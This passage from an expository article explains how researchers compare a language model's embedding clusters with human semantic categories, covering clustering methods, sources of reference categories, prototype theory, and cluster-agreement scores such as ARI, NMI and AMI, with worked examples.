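# Comparing a model's concept clusters with human semantic categories, and what a match shows about understanding

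## Concept clusters, human categories and the claims drawn from a match

A language model is a program that learns to predict words from large amounts of text. It represents each word as a list of numbers, which researchers call an embedding, and words that people use in similar ways tend to have similar embeddings. Researchers can therefore group embeddings by closeness and check whether the groups match categories that people use, such as birds, fruit or tools. Each group is a concept cluster, which may correspond to a concept that the model has learned. The human categories that researchers compare the clusters with are the reference categories.

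Comparing a model's concept clusters with human categories is part of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models, but it also draws on linguistics and the psychology of concepts. The results are easy to overinterpret. Some researchers conclude only that a model's internal numbers carry information about categories, while others also speak of understanding.

### From words to embeddings

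The idea behind embeddings dates from the 1950s, when linguists noticed that words with similar meanings appear in similar surroundings. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) call this link the distributional hypothesis in their textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*. The simplest way to turn it into numbers is to count neighbouring words, for example by recording how often each of six words appears within a few words of *wings*, *juice* and *nails* in some body of text. The counts below are invented.

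| | wings | juice | nails |
|---|---|---|---|
| robin | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| crow | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| apple | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| pear | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| hammer | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| saw | 3 | 1 | 6 |

Each row is an embedding, a point in three-dimensional space. Robin and crow lie close together, as do apple and pear. *Saw* has a 3 under *wings* because it is also the past tense of *see*, and people see things that have wings.

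Modern systems learn embeddings instead of building them from word counts. In word2vec, an influential method from 2013, every word starts with a random vector. A small classifier predicts whether one word is likely to occur near another, and training shifts the vector for *apricot* towards that of a real neighbour such as *jam* and away from those of words drawn at random. Jurafsky and Martin explain that the resulting vectors have between 50 and 1,000 dimensions, none with a clear meaning of its own. Word2vec's embeddings are static, meaning that each word has the same vector in every sentence.

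A present-day language model also starts with a static embedding for each token, which is a word or part of a word. The model's layers then update these vectors with information from the surrounding text, and a vector taken from one of these layers is called a contextual embedding. *Saw* has different contextual embeddings in a sentence about carpentry and a sentence about birdwatching, but the same static embedding in both.

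### From embeddings to clusters

Researchers in this literature mostly group words with one of two procedures. In the first, k-means, the researcher chooses the number of clusters, k, in advance. The algorithm starts with k points as provisional centres, assigns every word to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its words, and repeats these two steps until no word changes cluster.

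Suppose that k is three and the starting centres are robin, crow and apple, a poor choice because it includes two birds and no tool. On the first pass, pear joins apple, while hammer and saw join crow, which is the nearest centre although all three are far away. The centre of crow's group then moves to the average of crow, hammer and saw, roughly (3.3, 0.3, 5.3). Crow is now much closer to robin than to its own centre, so it joins robin on the second pass. The groups are now birds, fruit and tools, and a third pass changes nothing. No pass can increase the total squared distance between words and their centres, so the procedure always settles, but an unlucky start can leave it with a grouping worse than the best possible.

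Agglomerative clustering starts with every word as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until only one is left. The record of merges is a tree, which the analyst can cut at any height. When clusters have several members, the analyst must choose how to measure closeness. The textbook entry *Single-link and complete-link clustering* gives two options, the similarity of the clusters' most similar members or that of their most dissimilar members. Ward's method, a common alternative, merges the pair of clusters that adds least to the total squared distance between words and their cluster centres.

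Ward's method merges robin with crow, then apple with pear, then hammer with saw. Cutting the tree at this point reproduces the three human categories. But the next merge joins the birds to the tools, because the stray 3 in the row for *saw* brings the tools closer to the birds. The tree therefore doesn't match human categories at the next level up, where robins and apples belong together as living things.

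### What the analyst decides

The comparison depends on choices that researchers make, the most visible being the number of clusters. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) lists sample clusters from k-means runs on the output embeddings of OLMoE-1B-7B, an open language model. With 10 clusters, the example is a collection of word stems such as "analys" and "correl". With 1,000 there is a cluster of economic terms, and with 5,000 there is a cluster for bees, which holds *bee*, *bees*, *Honey* and also "hone", presumably as a fragment of *honey*. Under this method, whether the model counts as having a concept of bees depends on how many clusters the researcher chose.

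Researchers choose the number of clusters, k, in different ways. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) applied Ward's method to about 210,000 word occurrences from news text, using contextual embeddings from BERT, an early language model. They tried two standard methods for choosing k, found both unreliable, and settled on 1,000 by trial and error to avoid both very large clusters and many tiny ones. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) set k to the number of categories in the human data. This simplifies scoring but gives the clustering procedure one fact about the human grouping in advance.

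The choice of distance measure can change which words count as similar. Frequent words have longer count vectors because they have more neighbours of every kind, so many researchers compare the vectors' directions instead of their positions. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Jurafsky and Martin give real counts from Wikipedia of how often *cherry*, *digital* and *information* appear near *pie*, *data* and *computer*. By cosine, *digital* and *information* are almost identical, at 0.996. By straight-line distance, *digital* is nearer to *cherry* (about 2,400 units) than to *information* (about 2,800), because *information* is so common.

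To get contextual embeddings, Shani and colleagues also had to choose a sentence in which to place each item. They tested eight templates on eight models and chose "This is a ...". Many items split into several tokens (RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, needed 2.3 per item on average), so the researchers had to combine the token vectors into one. They compared four methods, including keeping only the first vector or only the last, and chose averaging all the vectors as the most consistent.

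Shani and colleagues scored every layer against the human categories and reported each model's best layer score, alongside static and average scores. The best-layer score is a reasonable measure of whether the categories are prominent anywhere in the network. But it is the highest of many scores, and the layer was selected by how well it matched the human categories.

### Sparse autoencoders

Clustering puts each item in exactly one group, which suits *hammer* better than *saw*. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) relaxes that restriction. It is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one, that is, on the vectors at some chosen layer. Its first half converts an activation *x* into a long list *z* of non-negative numbers, called latents. The second half tries to rebuild *x* from *z*. In a common version, training minimises

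‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

where x̂ is the rebuilt activation. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilding. The second penalises activity, so that only a few latents are above zero for any given input, and the analyst sets λ to fix the balance between the two.

Each latent contributes its own fixed direction to the rebuilt vector. To interpret a latent, researchers collect the passages that activate it most strongly and look for what the passages have in common. If they are all about birds, the researchers may call it a bird latent. *Robin* could activate both that latent and another for first names, whereas k-means would assign it to only one cluster. The result still depends on the researchers, who choose the number of latents, much as they would choose the number of clusters, and label each latent by reading examples.

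### Where the reference categories come from

Dictionaries are one source of human categories, above all WordNet, an electronic database of English begun at Princeton. Its basic unit is the synset, a set of synonyms that stands for one concept (Miller, 1995). Noun synsets form a taxonomy through the relation "is a kind of". For example, a sugar maple is a kind of maple, a maple is a kind of tree, and a tree is a kind of plant. Version 3.0 has 117,597 synsets for 155,327 distinct words and phrases, according to WordNet's *wnstats* page. A word belongs to as many synsets as it has senses. *Leaf* has one for the plant organ, one for the sheet of paper and one for the hinged part of a table. Shani and colleagues count 28 for *saw*, most of them senses of the verb *see*. Anyone who scores a cluster against WordNet must therefore decide which sense of a word to use and which level of the taxonomy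 to compare.

Linguists' tag sets are a second source, and they label words in running text by part of speech, grammatical role or broad type of meaning. Dalvi and colleagues used several, together with WordNet and LIWC, a word list that sorts vocabulary under psychological headings. They define a concept as any group of words that people find meaningful, which includes words that share only a prefix, such as "anti", as well as the names of ice-hockey teams.

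The third source is category norms, which psychologists collect by asking people what belongs to a category and how well it fits. To study why some members seem better examples than others, Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, took 20 items for each of six categories from earlier ratings. Among the fruits, apple ranks second, pear fifth and tomato nineteenth. Tomato also ranks twelfth among the vegetables. A partition allows each item only one group, so it must get tomato wrong on one of the two lists.

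### Typicality and fuzzy edges

On the classical view, a category has a definition, and whatever meets it is a full member. Rosch and Mervis tested the rival idea that members are linked by family resemblance, meaning overlapping attributes that each belong to some of them. They gave 400 students a minute and a half per item to list the attributes of things like chairs and apples. If categories had definitions, the lists for each category should have had a set of attributes in common. In four of the six categories only one attribute applied to all 20 items, and in the other two none did. The one attribute that all the fruits shared was "you eat it", which also applies to many other things. The remaining attributes each belonged to some members of a category, as family resemblance predicts. The items with the most widely shared attributes were also the ones that people had rated as the best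 examples.

That finding is a pillar of prototype theory, which holds that people organise a category around its clearest cases. Typicality is the measure of how good an example an item is: a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. (A rival account, exemplar theory, explains the same ratings by similarity to remembered instances.)

Typicality differs from degree of membership. A penguin is a poor example of a bird, but nobody doubts that it is one. For some other items, membership itself is unclear. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked 30 students to judge 540 pairs, such as apple and fruit, in two separate sessions. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and that a cucumber is not. They disagreed with one another about moderately typical items such as bookends, and often changed their own answers between sessions.

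*Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness* (Hampton, 2007) relates typicality to membership with a threshold model in which both depend on an item's similarity to the concept. Typicality keeps rising with similarity, while membership stays near zero, climbs through a borderline region, and then levels off at one. Robin and penguin are both past the threshold, but robin is further past it. The membership curve closely fits McCloskey and Glucksberg's data.

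The model also shows that a plain comparison of clusters leaves out blurred boundaries and degrees of typicality. Hampton elsewhere describes prototypes as the centres of clusters of similar objects, with the centre agreed and the boundary open to dispute, which sounds much like k-means. He adds that treating similarity as a space imposes stricter constraints than prototypes need. But k-means output only lists which group each item belongs to. It replaces people's blurred boundaries with sharp ones and discards each item's distance from the centre, the quantity most likely to correspond to typicality.

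### Three claims

The weakest claim a match might support is that the human category can be recovered from the representation. This means that someone with only the embeddings and a standard procedure could rebuild the human grouping better than chance. The evidence is an agreement score, compared with the score of a baseline that has learned no meanings. This standard is low, since the table of invented counts meets it when divided into three clusters, and nobody would say the table knows what a bird is.

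A stronger claim is that the model's representation is organised as people's is. For this to hold, typical members should lie nearer the centre of a cluster than atypical ones, doubtful cases should fall near the edges, and broader categories should contain narrower ones in the way people nest them. Correct group membership is not enough, because a model could gather all the birds into one tight cluster with the penguin in the middle and still score perfectly on recovery. Shani and colleagues therefore test separately whether categories are recoverable and whether similarity to the category name follows human typicality ratings.

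The strongest claim is that the model understands the category. Supporting it requires evidence about use, for instance whether the model draws on its grouping of birds when it answers a question about an unfamiliar one, and whether altering the grouping alters the answer. It also requires some account of what understanding is. Cluster analysis supplies neither, but some papers still describe their results in terms of understanding. Shani and colleagues describe the best-scoring layer as the place where "conceptual understanding is maximized", although they disclaim any equivalence with human cognition. Grindrod and Grindrod (2025), in *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, sorted RoBERTa's static embeddings into 200 clusters, listed 67 as clear cases of words united by meaning, and concluded that language models "succeed in understanding" by means of a kind of mental dictionary.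 But they had stipulated at the outset that the models understand words in some sense, and asked what that understanding consists of, so their clusters are evidence about where word meanings are stored, not about whether the models understand them.

A failed match would not show that a model lacks a human category. K-means gives every dimension of an embedding equal weight, so its clusters could follow capital letters or word endings even if the model relied on a few dimensions that separate birds from everything else.

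## Scores for comparing two groupings

Several scores measure how well a model's clusters agree with human categories. The choice of score matters because the same clusters can get a perfect result on one and zero on another. This can happen even with 12 words in three categories of four: birds (robin, crow, owl, duck), fruit (apple, pear, plum, fig) and tools (hammer, saw, drill, file).

Grouping A keeps the birds together but swaps *fig* and *file*, so its other two clusters each hold three right words and one wrong one. Grouping B puts every word in its own cluster. Whoever produced grouping A almost certainly had some information about the categories, but anyone could produce grouping B without reading the words.

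The usual scores all start from a contingency table, which counts the words each cluster shares with each category. This is the table for grouping A.

| | birds | fruit | tools | total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cluster 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| cluster 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| cluster 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| total | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

The scores depend only on nᵢⱼ, the number of words that cluster i shares with category j; aᵢ, the size of cluster i; bⱼ, the size of category j; and N, the total number of words.

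### Purity

To compute purity, a researcher labels each cluster with its most common category and counts the words that fit their label.

purity = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ nᵢⱼ

Grouping A has a purity of (4 + 3 + 3)/12 = 0.83. Grouping B has a purity of 12/12 = 1.00, because a cluster of one word cannot be mixed. Rosenberg and Hirschberg (2007) explain in *V-Measure* that purity reflects only whether each cluster is unmixed, not whether a category's members stay together. Splitting a cluster can never lower purity, so purity tends to rise with the number of clusters.

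Purity also has a minimum well above zero. Any cluster of four words drawn from three categories must contain at least two from the same category, so no grouping into three clusters of four can score below 0.50 here. And purity doesn't reflect how the misfits are distributed. Rosenberg and Hirschberg compare two ways of sorting 15 items from three classes into three clusters of five. In both, every cluster has three items from its main class, but the other two items come from a single class in one version and from two different classes in the other. Purity is 0.60 for both, even though the first version is tidier because each cluster contains fewer classes.

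The name does not always refer to the same calculation. Fränti (2026), in *How to evaluate clustering with ground truth?*, describes purity as matching each category to its best cluster, the reverse of the formula above. Computed that way, grouping A still scores 0.83, but grouping B drops from 1.00 to 0.25. (In a related method, researchers count a cluster as matched only if the share of words with its main label passes a threshold.)

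### Counting pairs

The Rand index compares groupings by looking at pairs of words, so it doesn't require labelling the clusters. Two groupings agree on a pair if both put the two words together or both keep them apart. Twelve words form 66 pairs. Let M be this total, P the number of pairs that share a cluster, Q the number that share a category, and T the number that share both.

Rand index = (T + (M − P − Q + T)) / M

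A set of four words contains six pairs, so the three sets in each grouping contain 18, and P and Q are both 18 for grouping A. Its perfect cluster adds six pairs to T and each of the other two adds three, so T is 12. The number of pairs that are apart in both groupings is 66 − 18 − 18 + 12 = 42. The Rand index is therefore (12 + 42)/66 = 0.82.

Grouping B puts every word in its own group and still scores 0.73, because 48 of the 66 pairs of words belong in different categories. The problem grows with the number of categories. With 100 categories of equal size and many words, putting every word in its own group would score about 0.99. Fränti reports that the index is close to 1 for almost any reasonable clustering, and it is the only score he advises against outright.

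The adjusted Rand index (ARI) subtracts the agreement expected by chance. If the words were shuffled among the clusters without changing the clusters' sizes, any given pair would land in the same cluster with probability P/M, where P is the number of pairs that share a cluster and M is the total number of pairs. Since Q pairs share a category, PQ/M pairs would share both a cluster and a category on average.

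ARI = (T − PQ/M) / ((P + Q)/2 − PQ/M)

The denominator makes identical groupings score 1. For grouping A, PQ/M is 18 × 18/66 = 4.91, and the ARI is (12 − 4.91)/(18 − 4.91) = 0.54. For grouping B, both T and P are zero, so the ARI is 0. A score below zero means that the groupings agree less than shuffled ones would on average.

Rabbany and Zaïane (2014), in *Generalization of Clustering Agreements and Distances for Overlapping Clusters and Network Communities*, explain why a score should have a fixed zero point. A score of 0.7 is strong evidence of agreement if random groupings get 0.2, but weak evidence if they get 0.6. Readers can't tell which applies from an uncorrected score alone.

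### Counting information

Another family of scores asks how much a word's cluster reveals about its category. The uncertainty about the category of a randomly chosen word is the entropy of the categories,

H = −Σⱼ (bⱼ/N) log₂(bⱼ/N)

which is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits for three equal categories. Suppose that someone then learns which cluster of grouping A the word is in. If it is the bird cluster, no uncertainty remains. If it is one of the others, the odds are three to one, which leaves 0.81 bits. The average over all 12 words is 0.54 bits. Mutual information (MI) is the reduction, 1.58 − 0.54 = 1.04 bits, and can also be computed directly from the table.

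MI = Σᵢⱼ (nᵢⱼ/N) log₂(N nᵢⱼ / (aᵢ bⱼ))

Normalized mutual information (NMI) rescales mutual information to lie between 0 and 1, most often by dividing it by the mean of the two groupings' entropies.

NMI = MI / ½(H(clusters) + H(categories))

The three equal clusters of grouping A also have an entropy of 1.58 bits, so its NMI is 1.04/1.58 = 0.66. In grouping B, each cluster holds one word, so the cluster determines the category and the MI is 1.58 bits, the highest possible. Its NMI is below 1 only because its 12 single-word clusters have a higher entropy than the categories, log₂ 12 = 3.58 bits. Dividing 1.58 by the mean of 1.58 and 3.58 gives 0.61, only slightly less than grouping A's score.

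Researchers also use divisors other than the mean. *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity* (Gates and Ahn, 2017) lists six upper bounds that have been proposed. Those based on the two entropies all give 0.66 for grouping A, because its two entropies are equal. Grouping B gets 0.44 with the larger entropy as divisor, 0.61 with the mean and 1.00 with the smaller entropy. With the geometric mean it gets 0.665, slightly above grouping A's 0.659. An NMI is hard to interpret unless the paper reporting it names the divisor.

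Rosenberg and Hirschberg's V-measure is based on two scores derived from MI, homogeneity and completeness. Homogeneity is MI divided by the entropy of the categories, and is 1 when no cluster mixes categories. Completeness is MI divided by the entropy of the clusters, and is 1 when no category is spread over several clusters. V-measure is their harmonic mean, which a researcher can weight towards either score. With equal weights it is 2MI/(H(clusters) + H(categories)), which is the NMI above. Reporting the two scores separately also shows how a grouping differs from the categories. Grouping A has 0.66 for both, while grouping B has a homogeneity of 1.00 and a completeness of 0.44, because it doesn't mix categories but spreads them over several clusters.

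These formulas work for any number of clusters, and Rosenberg and Hirschberg call the calculations independent of that number, but the expected score of a random grouping still changes with it. When the words are shuffled among three clusters of four, the average NMI is 0.21. With six clusters of two, the average is 0.41, and with 12 single-word clusters, the NMI is always 0.61.

Adjusted mutual information (AMI) removes this average in the same way as ARI.

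AMI = (MI − E[MI]) / (½(H(clusters) + H(categories)) − E[MI])

Here E[MI] is the expected MI when the words are shuffled at random. For grouping A, every row and column of the table adds up to four. Of the 495 ways to choose the four words of a cluster, 70 include none from a given category, 224 include one, 168 include two, 32 include three and one includes all four. A cell's term in the MI formula averages 0.037 bits over the 495 choices, so the nine cells together give an E[MI] of 0.34 bits. The AMI is therefore (1.04 − 0.34)/(1.58 − 0.34) = 0.57. For grouping B, every shuffle gives the same 1.58 bits as the original, so the numerator is 0 and so is the AMI.

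### B-cubed, and three groupings side by side

B-cubed calculates precision and recall for each word. A word's precision is the share of its cluster that belongs to its category, counting the word itself, and its recall is the share of its category that is in its cluster. Researchers average each measure over all the words and take the harmonic mean of the two averages. In grouping A, precision and recall are both 1 for each bird, 3/4 for the six other correctly placed words, and 1/4 for *fig* and *file*, so the score is 0.75. Grouping B has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/4, which is above zero only because each word counts itself, so its score is 0.40.

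Like the Rand index, B-cubed depends on which words share both a cluster and a category, but it gives equal weight to every word rather than every pair of words. *A comparison of extrinsic clustering evaluation metrics based on formal constraints* reports that, of a wide range of scores, only B-cubed meets all of the paper's formal requirements. The paper also offers a modified version for overlapping groups. B-cubed is not corrected for chance, so shuffling the words of grouping A still gives an average score of 0.45.

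For comparison, grouping C divides the same words into clusters of two, splitting each of the three categories in half without mixing words from different categories.

| | A: two words swapped | C: six unmixed pairs | B: every word alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purity | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rand index | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| NMI | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| B-cubed | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| ARI | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
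| AMI | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.00 |

Only the corrected scores put grouping B at zero. A researcher who compared models by purity could raise any model's score by asking for more clusters. NMI has the same fault to a lesser degree. The corrected scores still rank A and C differently. Which is better depends on whether mixing categories is worse than splitting them, and that can't be determined from the contingency tables alone.

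### What "chance" means

ARI and AMI share a general form, in which S is the raw score.

adjusted score = (S − expected S) / (maximum S − expected S)

A score of 0 means that the grouping did as well as the average random grouping, so the score depends on which random groupings are included in the average. The usual ARI and AMI use the permutation model, which shuffles words among clusters but keeps each cluster's size. Gates and Ahn point out that this model often does not fit the clustering method. K-means, for instance, fixes the number of clusters but not their sizes. They work out two alternatives, one that averages over all groupings with the same number of clusters and one that averages over all possible groupings. When there is a reference grouping, they also recommend a one-sided comparison, in which only the clusters vary at random and the human categories stay fixed.

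In the one-sided calculation, the expected Rand index is sq + (1 − s)(1 − q), where q is the share of word pairs that belong to the same category (18/66 in the example) and s is the probability that a random grouping puts a given pair together. The choice of random model affects only s. These are the results for grouping A.

| Random groupings | How many exist | s | Expected Rand index | Adjusted score |
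|---|---|---|---|---|
| same cluster sizes | 5,775 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| same number of clusters | 86,526 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| any grouping | 4,213,597 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.47 |

Grouping B scores 0 in the first two cases, since there is only one way to put 12 words into 12 clusters. It scores 0.21 when the baseline is an average over all possible groupings, because most of those put some words together wrongly and grouping B puts none together. This baseline therefore brings back the reward for fragmentation that the correction was meant to remove. Gates and Ahn warn in general terms that a random model can be too random as well as not random enough.

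Their tests on real data show larger effects. They ran k-means 400 times on 1,797 images of handwritten digits, with ten clusters each time, and almost every run produced different cluster sizes. The usual ARI was consistently higher than the one-sided version with a fixed number of clusters, and most runs ranked differently under the two scores. They also clustered tissue samples from 35 cancer studies by gene activity. In seven studies, including some with ARIs above 0.4, the result was better than chance by the usual ARI but worse than chance by the one-sided version. In three others, the reverse was true.

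Gates and Ahn sensibly advise using a random baseline that holds fixed whatever the clustering method holds fixed. For k-means, or for a tree cut into a chosen number of clusters, that means fixing the number of clusters but not their sizes. A uniform draw from all possible groupings is still artificial, because k-means never draws groupings uniformly, even from meaningless data, and Gates and Ahn acknowledge that other distributions may fit better. Running an untrained model through the same clustering procedure is a more direct check on what the procedure produces by itself.

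Researchers can also choose a different maximum for ARI. Lippitt, Bedrick and Carlson (2026), in *Adjusted Similarity Measures and a Violation of Expectations*, describe a hierarchical version that replaces (P + Q)/2 in the denominator with the smaller of P and Q, so the score reaches 1 whenever one grouping is a subdivision of the other. Grouping C would rise from 0.42 to 1.00. That is reasonable if a researcher regards finer clusters as correct but more detailed, but misleading if the researcher wants the human categories themselves. Lippitt and colleagues also show that correcting for chance can fail if the random model uses the observed data in the wrong way, including an example where the adjusted score can never be positive.

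### The case against NMI

In Fränti's review, one result on a test set with 100 true clusters had 18 clusters in the wrong place but still scored an NMI of 0.96. In *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*, Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023) explain why such scores occur and argue that NMI is biased for two separate reasons.

Jerdee and colleagues treat MI as the information saved when one person sends the human categories to another who already has the clusters. The sender can first transmit the contingency table and then specify which of the labellings consistent with it is correct. Standard MI counts the information needed for the second step but not for the table. This omission hardly matters when the clusters are few and large. In grouping B, however, the table has 12 rows, each with a single 1 in the column for that word's category,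 so the table alone gives every word's category. Jerdee and colleagues call the result "maximally" wrong, because a grouping that contains no information about the categories gets the highest possible MI.

The other bias comes from NMI's divisor, an average that includes the clusters' own entropy, so two clusterings of the same words can have different divisors. Jerdee and colleagues construct a case in which one clustering has the higher MI and the other has the higher NMI. They argue that rescaling, which was meant to make the numbers easier to read, should not change which clustering ranks higher.

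Their remedy first accounts for the information needed to describe the table, which gives the reduced mutual information. It then divides this by the value the human categories would get when compared with themselves, which is the same for every clustering. For single-word clusters and equal-sized categories, the reduced mutual information is exactly 0. Both steps are necessary. Changing only the divisor and keeping standard MI would raise grouping B's score from 0.61 to a perfect 1.00, because only the entropy of the clusters was lowering it.

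To see whether the bias affects conclusions, Jerdee and colleagues generated artificial networks with known communities and scored several algorithms on how well they recovered them. One algorithm, set to look for small communities, found far too many in some of the networks. It often scored highest on standard NMI in those networks, and got a positive score even where the communities were too faint for any algorithm to detect. A version that found fewer communities scored better on the reduced measure. Both measures use only the contingency table, so the same bias applies to word clusters.

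Romano, Vinh and colleagues (2015), in *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures*, used random groupings to show that NMI is biased toward groupings with more clusters. They took 100 items in four reference groups, generated random groupings with between two and ten clusters, and picked the one with the highest NMI. Over 5,000 repetitions, they picked a grouping with ten clusters disproportionately often. AMI reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

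Jerdee and colleagues also object to AMI. Most shuffles of the words spread each category evenly over the clusters, so AMI's correction mostly reflects tables unlike those from a partly successful clustering. In their network tests, though, AMI and the reduced measure gave fairly similar results. For comparing word clusters with human categories, switching from NMI to either one matters much more than choosing between them.

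### When to use ARI and when to use AMI

ARI and AMI differ mainly in how much weight they give to large clusters. A cluster of 60 words contains 1,770 pairs and a cluster of 20 contains 190, so ARI, which is based on pairs, mostly reflects the large one. MI compares each cell of the table with the count expected by chance, which gives more weight to a small cluster that closely matches a small category.

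Gates (2025), in *Unifying Information-Theoretic and Pair-Counting Clustering Similarity*, constructs three comparisons that have the same ARI, 0.342, but very different NMI. Each compares two groupings of 100 items, both with groups of 60, 20 and 20. In the first, the large groups share 49 items and the small ones match only loosely, and NMI is 0.218. In the last, the large groups share just 40 items but one small group matches perfectly, and NMI is 0.598. An intermediate case has an NMI of 0.386. Since the group sizes are the same throughout, a different number of clusters cannot explain the differences in NMI.

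Romano and colleagues show that ARI and AMI belong to one family of scores, in which a single parameter sets how strongly unmixed clusters count. They recommend ARI when the reference categories are large and equal in size, and AMI when the sizes are uneven and some categories are small. One of their examples has three reference categories of 50 items each. A clustering with one perfect cluster and two split 44 to 6 has the higher AMI. A second clustering has no perfect cluster, but its clusters contain 48, 46 and 46 correct items, which is two more in total, and it has the higher ARI. Groupings A and C of the 12 words show the same tendency, since C has only unmixed clusters and scores higher than A on AMI but not on ARI.

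By this rule, ARI suits lists like those of Rosch and Mervis, at least in that their six categories are equal in size, with 20 items each. AMI suits categories taken from WordNet, where one group may have hundreds of members and another only a few. Romano and colleagues observe that many researchers report both scores and leave readers to interpret them. Reporting both is still better than reporting one, provided the researchers also give the sizes of the clusters and categories, because a large gap between the scores is a sign that agreement differs between large and small groups.

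### Significance and size

A score above zero may be due to chance, and researchers can test this by checking how often random groupings score as high. Of the 5,775 ways to divide the 12 words into three clusters of four, one matches the categories exactly. Another 48 score the same as grouping A because they keep one category intact and exchange one word between the other two. The probability that such a random grouping scores at least as high as grouping A is therefore 49/5,775, or about 0.008.

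Another example has 1,200 words in three categories of 400 and three clusters of 400. Each cluster contains 160 words from one category and 120 from each of the other two. Knowing a word's cluster helps only a little in guessing its category, since the guess would be right 40% of the time instead of 33%, and the ARI is 0.008. But a table this uneven would arise by chance less than once in ten thousand times, so the result is far more statistically significant than the one for grouping A, which has an ARI of 0.54.

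Significance depends on the number of words as well as the strength of the agreement. Romano and colleagues define a standardised score, the number of standard deviations between MI and its expected value, and prove that its p-value is below 1/(1 + score²). A score of 4.46 is therefore enough for p < 0.05. They also prove that the random variation shrinks towards zero as the number of items grows, so with enough words even slight agreement gets a very large standardised score. In studies that cluster tens of thousands of words, a tiny p-value is almost guaranteed and is weak evidence that the clusters resemble human categories. ARI and AMI measure the size of the agreement, although neither is the percentage of words placed correctly. For example, Grouping A has 83% of its words in the right place and an ARI of 0.54.

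### Giving the model the number of categories

The number of clusters affects every score, so researchers often set it equal to the number of human categories, as Shani and colleagues did. This removes the advantage of having many clusters, but it also gives the clustering algorithm some information about the human categories in advance.

The 12 words can be grouped in 4,213,597 ways, of which 86,526 have three clusters. If every grouping is equally likely beforehand, identifying the right one takes about 22 bits of information. Knowing that it has three clusters provides 5.6 of those bits, about a quarter of the total. Restricting the search to clusters of equal size would provide another 3.9 bits.

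Correcting for chance does not solve this. The random model also has three clusters, so the correction removes only the agreement expected from that number alone. It cannot show whether the embeddings themselves point to three clusters. If the words formed six tight pairs, as in grouping C, k-means with k set to three would have to merge them, and could produce the human categories because the researcher had asked for three groups. A high score would then show that the embeddings can be divided in the human way when the number of categories is known, but not that they fall most naturally into three groups.

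## Matching clusters and hierarchies to existing taxonomies

Researchers do not expect a model's clusters to reproduce all of the thousands of categories in a dictionary such as WordNet. With large taxonomies, they therefore tend to count how many clusters fit inside some existing category, which is a less demanding test than whether the two groupings agree. Dalvi and colleagues introduced this method in their study of BERT. They also asked people to judge the clusters directly, and the two tests gave very different results.

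### Two verdicts on the same clusters

The study began with 250,000 sentences of news text, about five million tokens. Ward's method needs roughly 400 gigabytes of memory for 200,000 vectors, so the researchers cut the data to about 210,000 word occurrences. They removed words that occurred only once, words that occurred more than ten times, and closed-class words such as prepositions. They then grouped the embeddings from each layer into 1,000 clusters.

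Three annotators judged 279 clusters drawn at random from the final layer. They saw each cluster as a word cloud, with the sentences its words came from, and decided whether it was meaningful. They accepted 243, or 87.1%. Given the sample size, the figure for all 1,000 clusters is probably within about three points of that. The reported agreement between annotators is fairly high (a kappa of 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but it was measured between each annotator and the final, consolidated answers, which the annotators' own answers had helped determine.

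For the second test, Dalvi and colleagues labelled the word occurrences with existing categories and counted a cluster as matched if at least 90% of its tokens had the same label. These are some of the results for the final layer.

| Existing categories | Clusters matched, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Part of speech | 297 |
| Casing, such as an initial capital | 229 |
| Semantic tags | 96 |
| WordNet categories | 39 |
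| First word of a sentence | 35 |
| LIWC psychological categories | 15 |

The rows overlap because a cluster can match more than one kind of category. Annotators found a meaning in almost nine out of ten clusters, but fewer than one in 25 matched WordNet, the largest catalogue of word meanings among these sources.

Much of the gap comes from what counted as meaningful. The annotators could accept any group of words that were similar in meaning, grammar or form, such as a set of two-digit numbers. They also wrote their labels after seeing the words, and ended up with 174, including ones for places in Germany, characters from *Game of Thrones* and words related to wine. Few taxonomies have a category for *Game of Thrones*, and a taxonomy fixed in advance can't add one to fit a cluster.

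Other clusters fail to match because they combine words that a taxonomy separates. One contains singular and plural nouns for foods and plants. The tag set separates singular from plural nouns, and WordNet separates foods from plants, so the cluster matches neither, even though its words are clearly related.

A match can also be uninformative. BERT had one cluster of decimal numbers used as percentages and another of decimal numbers used for sums of money. Both match the part of speech "cardinal number", which misses the distinction between them. A cluster of German place names matches "proper noun" just as well as a random set of proper nouns would. The 30% for parts of speech is therefore the share of clusters that stay inside a grammatical category, and it doesn't mean that grammar is the reason their words cluster together.

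The labels themselves may favour grammar. In *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier built on BERT to tag the news text with parts of speech, so its mistakes may follow BERT's own representation. They took the WordNet and LIWC labels from word lists, which give a word the same labels in every sentence. Matches with both lists were most common in the static embeddings and the lower layers, and declined after the middle of the network. The researchers suggest this is because labels that ignore context suit embeddings that also ignore it. Averaged over all layers, WordNet matched between 11% and 21% of clusters, depending on the model, and LIWC between 5% and 16%, so the 3.9% and 1.5% in BERT's final layer are unusually low.

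### Alignment and coverage

Sajjad and colleagues turned the 90% rule into a general definition. Let c be a cluster, h a human category and θ a threshold. The cluster is θ-aligned with the category if

|c ∩ h| / |c| ≥ θ

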